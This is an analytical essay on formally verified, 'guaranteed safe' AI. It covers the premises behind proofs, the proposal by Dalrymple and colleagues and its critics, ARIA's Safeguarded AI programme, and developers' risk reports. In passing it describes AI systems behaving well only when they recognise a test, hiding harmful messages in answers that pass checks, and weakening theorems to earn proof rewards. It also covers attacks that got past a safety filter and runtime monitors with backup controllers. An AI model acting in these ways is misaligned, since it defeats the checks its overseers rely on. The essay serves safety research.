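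## What a proof assumes about the world

A proof checker that no update can alter protects the proof, but it can't show that the proof is about the right thing. Suppose a developer has a checked proof that an agent never deletes the company's backups. Before concluding that the backups are safe, the developer also has to accept three premises:

1. The specification captures the harm.
2. The world model covers everything that can happen.
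3. The system in use is the one that the proof describes.

If these premises have a 2, 5 and 1 percent chance of being false, the backups are at least 92 percent likely to be safe, whether or not the three failures are independent. Improving the proof cannot raise that figure.

### How each premise can fail

A specification can be so badly written that the proof is worthless. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case from FaithformBench, a test of programs that translate mathematics into Lean. One program was given a deliberately wrong step, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The program's translation declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. It would be just as easy to prove that an agent never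 deletes backups if the proof assumed that the disk was both full and empty.

A specification can also be meaningful but too narrow. An agent that encrypts the backups and throws away the key has not deleted anything.

The world model can leave out something that an attacker can use. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have hacked formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of memory cells so often that bits flip in the neighbouring rows. Proofs about software usually assume that memory keeps its contents until a program writes to it. The proof is correct under that assumption, but the attacker can still change data that the attacker's program never accesses.

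Finally, the proof may describe a different system from the one in use. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude for a mathematical description of etcd, a database that uses a method called Raft to keep copies of its data consistent. Claude returned essentially the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd. A description of another program, ZooKeeper, kept old votes that the real code overwrites. Descriptions written by leading language models scored nearly 100 percent on syntax but only about 46 percent on agreement with the code.

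Developers can at least list the assumptions their proofs rely on. The Ethereum Foundation does this for Lean proofs about SP1, software that produces evidence that a program ran correctly. The proofs show that some of SP1's constraints match the instructions of a RISC-V processor. They apply to the running software only if the standard model of the processor is right, neither the programs that translated everything into Lean nor later processing changed its meaning, and the theorems are the right ones.

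### The case for guaranteed safety

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023 that developers build safe AI from formally verified parts, starting with the hardware. In Dalrymple and colleagues' summary of the plan, each sensor, memory chip and processor would come with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and reveals any tampering. Engineers would combine these parts into larger systems and verify each system by verifying its components. Where possible, AI programs would also replace neural networks with ordinary software that comes with a proof.

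Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous as aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, for which society already demands strong evidence of safety. They say tests can't supply that evidence for AI, partly because a system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. This is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for formal proof, since bridge engineers also rely on tests and generous safety margins.

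They also expect that developers could reuse a world model and specification for many AI systems, which would spread the cost. Companies or countries that distrust each other could check the same certificate, much as some nuclear treaties depend on each side being able to verify what the other does.

The world model is the difficult part, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide:

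| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A learned simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which developers test against models written by people |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |
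| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

One system can combine several levels, such as physical laws for the sensors and a much weaker model for the people around it. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the things people might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

One answer to the objection that the world is too complex is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, this bound is only 37 percent after 1,000 steps. Raising it to 99 percent requires an error rate of about 1 in 100,000. The rate must also hold for the actions the system chooses. A system that searches through thousands of plans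 for one the model predicts is safe may select a plan because the model is wrong about it.

They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker has to predict the results of only one plan, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose. The attacker's model could also be a black box that nobody else can check.

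Their remaining answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

### Objections and replies

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the proposal's supporters, describes the criticisms by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantial. It quotes Dickson as saying that any guarantee will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. In his example, engineers obtained a guarantee that the Perseverance rover's landing software would run as designed, but not that the landing on Mars would succeed or that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson adds that even a perfect model would need detailed data about the starting state, which nobody has for a human body or a society.

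A world model can be accurate without being exact. The model for the cart in the first section assumed that full braking always reduces the speed by 1 metre per second every second, which leaves out ice. If the developer assumes only that full braking achieves at least half that deceleration, the proof doesn't require a map of the ice. The safe region changes from p ≥ v²/2 to p ≥ v², so a cart moving at 2 metres per second has to be at least 4 metres from the wall instead of 2.

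So Dickson's demand for complete starting data is too strong. But more cautious assumptions permit fewer actions. If the track might have no grip at all, no moving cart heading for the wall is safe, and the model permits almost nothing. The proof also depends on braking never falling below the assumed minimum, and the developer has to establish this by measurement. One example in the reply is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation, with three extra springs representing the soft rubber of the bat. This simplification was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but its error had no certified limit.

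As a second line of defence, supporters propose a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup system if they diverge. In one design, an advanced controller may do anything that leaves the system in a state from which the backup can recover. The developer then needs to verify only a couple of steps ahead, which also answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees will cover only short periods. However, the design requires a backup that can always recover. A cart can brake and an agent can stop working, but neither the monitor nor the backup can restore a file once its last copy has been deleted.

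In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds draws on long experience with software testing to argue that a world model moves the problem without solving it, because the developer still has to convince people that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Hatfield-Dodds also criticises proofs that treat a network's floating-point numbers as real numbers. Computers round after every operation, so such a proof describes a slightly different network from the one that runs.

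Critics say that a proof moves the safety problem into its assumptions. Defenders reply that every safety method makes assumptions, and that explicit ones are easier to criticise and improve. This reply is convincing where experts can test the assumptions one at a time, as they can for brakes. It is much less convincing for a model of how thousands of users will respond to an agent's messages, because writing those assumptions down doesn't make them easier to test.

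The sharpest disagreement is about machines that synthesise DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving DNA is safe for humans is far beyond current science, and compares it to demanding a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argues that predicting how harmful a virus is would require simulating an entire body.

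The supporters reply that a narrower question would be enough. A virus can't infect a person unless it enters a cell, so a program could check whether any of the virus's proteins could interact with a protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets it in. This check would also block some useful gene therapies, and the supporters concede that the wider system they imagine is beyond current capabilities. The check avoids simulating the whole body, but some toxins can injure people without any virus entering a cell, so a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless would need specifications that cover more than cell entry.

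Critics have also suggested that a capable AI system could hide a harmful message or side effect in an answer that passes every check. The proposed defence is to prove that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 answers are acceptable, the choice among them can convey 10 bits. This defence suits a calculation with one right answer better than a computer program, which can usually be written in a huge number of ways.

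### Disagreements about facts and about standards

Part of the dispute is factual, and experience could settle it. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can write a model of a complex setting that is cautious enough to be sound but still allows useful actions. They also disagree about how much AI will help write such models, and whether that help will come before AI systems are too dangerous to use for it.

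The remaining disagreement is about how much assurance is enough. Dickson takes the supporters to be promising a failure rate of zero in the physical world, and would find their claims more reasonable if they offered only rough estimates. The reply rejects the choice between these two, and counts as a guarantee a proof that some failure has at most a 1 percent chance under a stated model. People could agree on every fact about such a proof and still disagree about whether it is strong enough to justify using the system.

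The two sides disagree less about language models than their argument suggests. The reply says that guaranteed safety is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal specification of safety. It recommends the approach for areas with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. Ordinary software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer.

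### Proofs have become cheaper, specifications less so

In 2024, the amount of work a proof required was itself a strong objection to formal certification. Experts took years to verify the roughly 8,700 lines of code in the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) gives the length of the proofs as 180 million lines, about 1.5 million per library. No one will read them all, so confidence in the result depends on the proof checker, the stated properties and the model of the computer. The proofs are about the compiled code that runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. This removes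 one way the verified system could differ from the one in use.

The libraries are a favourable case because they are finished software with fairly definite security requirements. Elsewhere, writing the right theorem is still difficult. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company works on formal verification, cite an agent that produced graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean, of which 89.5 percent compiled but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original. In another study, specifications that language models wrote for programs left out assumptions about the inputs, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. Language models acting as judges missed a quarter of these failures.

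Training could make this worse. If an agent earns a reward whenever a proof succeeds, weakening the theorem is an easy way to earn it. The locked theorem statements in the earlier work on barrier certificates prevent an agent from weakening a statement after someone has approved it. They don't help if the agent wrote the statement and nobody reviewed it.

Dickson expected AI to help more with proofs than with models and specifications. The evidence so far fits this, but it doesn't show that the difference will last. Language models can already look for counterexamples and surprising consequences of a draft specification, which helps the people who have to approve it. Developers can also translate code into a mathematical model with a program that follows fixed rules, instead of relying on a language model's reading of the code. If they find an error in a rule, they can correct every translation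 that used it. A check that takes less work is to run the mathematical model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results, although matching results don't prove that the two are equivalent.

These checks work for software because the developer can compare the model with the real program, but a model of the outside world can only be compared with data. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two ways to learn a world model that people could still inspect. A language model can write it as a probabilistic program for experts to audit, or a learning system can produce many candidate theories and weight each by how well it explains the data.

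The risk bound a proof can give depends on the weights given to rival theories of the world. Suppose one theory has a probability of 90 percent and gives an agent a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm, while a rival theory with the remaining 10 percent gives it a 20 percent chance. The average is about 2.1 percent, but a developer who doesn't trust the weights would have to use 20 percent. Neither figure is a bound if the true theory isn't one of the two. The conversation filter described earlier used a learned model of users' next messages, and some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded despite the filter's safety theorem.

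### The change of course at ARIA

The largest test of the idea has changed direction as a result. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public research funder. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to control the risks of other AI systems. ARIA hoped to provide the kind of quantitative guarantees people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

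In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the next phase of machine-learning work in its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would probably soon have many of the abilities the work was meant to develop. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for the work into tools for modelling and verification.

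ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks. It said that progress in AI had falsified the hypothesis that dangerous models might not become openly available. The original plan depended on this hypothesis, because a gatekeeper can't control a model that people can use without it. Nora Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann has since taken over as director from Dalrymple, who remains an adviser.

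The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. Its precedent is an American military research programme in which seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a funding notice from September 2026, teams will use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under stated assumptions about attackers. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each verified system. These attacks test the assumptions that the proof can't test, because attackers can do things the world model left out.

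The new focus does not settle the dispute about world models, since it starts where the models are easiest to write. Work on physical systems is at an earlier stage. Researchers on one project interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the supply processes and identified promising applications, which they are now working with companies to build and test. Other projects, listed in ARIA's *Funded projects*, study certificates for AI agents and mathematical languages for world models.

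Ammann's plan also recognises the critics' main point. Ammann writes that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need better ways to examine them. The plan treats another of Dickson's objections as an open problem: someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it applies to the system in front of them. The earlier reply to Dickson suggested cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware for this. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

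### The assurance that developers give today

AI companies publish written arguments, not proofs, that their most capable models are safe. These arguments are based on what the models can do, how they behave in tests and which safeguards are in place. Anthropic (2025) concluded in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 that the risk of harmful autonomous action was "very low, but not completely negligible". An internal team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report.

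In October 2026, METR reviewed a later risk report from Anthropic. METR tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment.

A safety argument based on a model's limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, the company already had a model for internal use that was somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5. A proof that the operating system blocks writes to the backup folder would not weaken this way, as long as its premises still held for the more capable model.

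Those premises include how the computers running the model are actually set up. The commentary also lists a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. A proof about a system with restrictions would not have applied to those agents.
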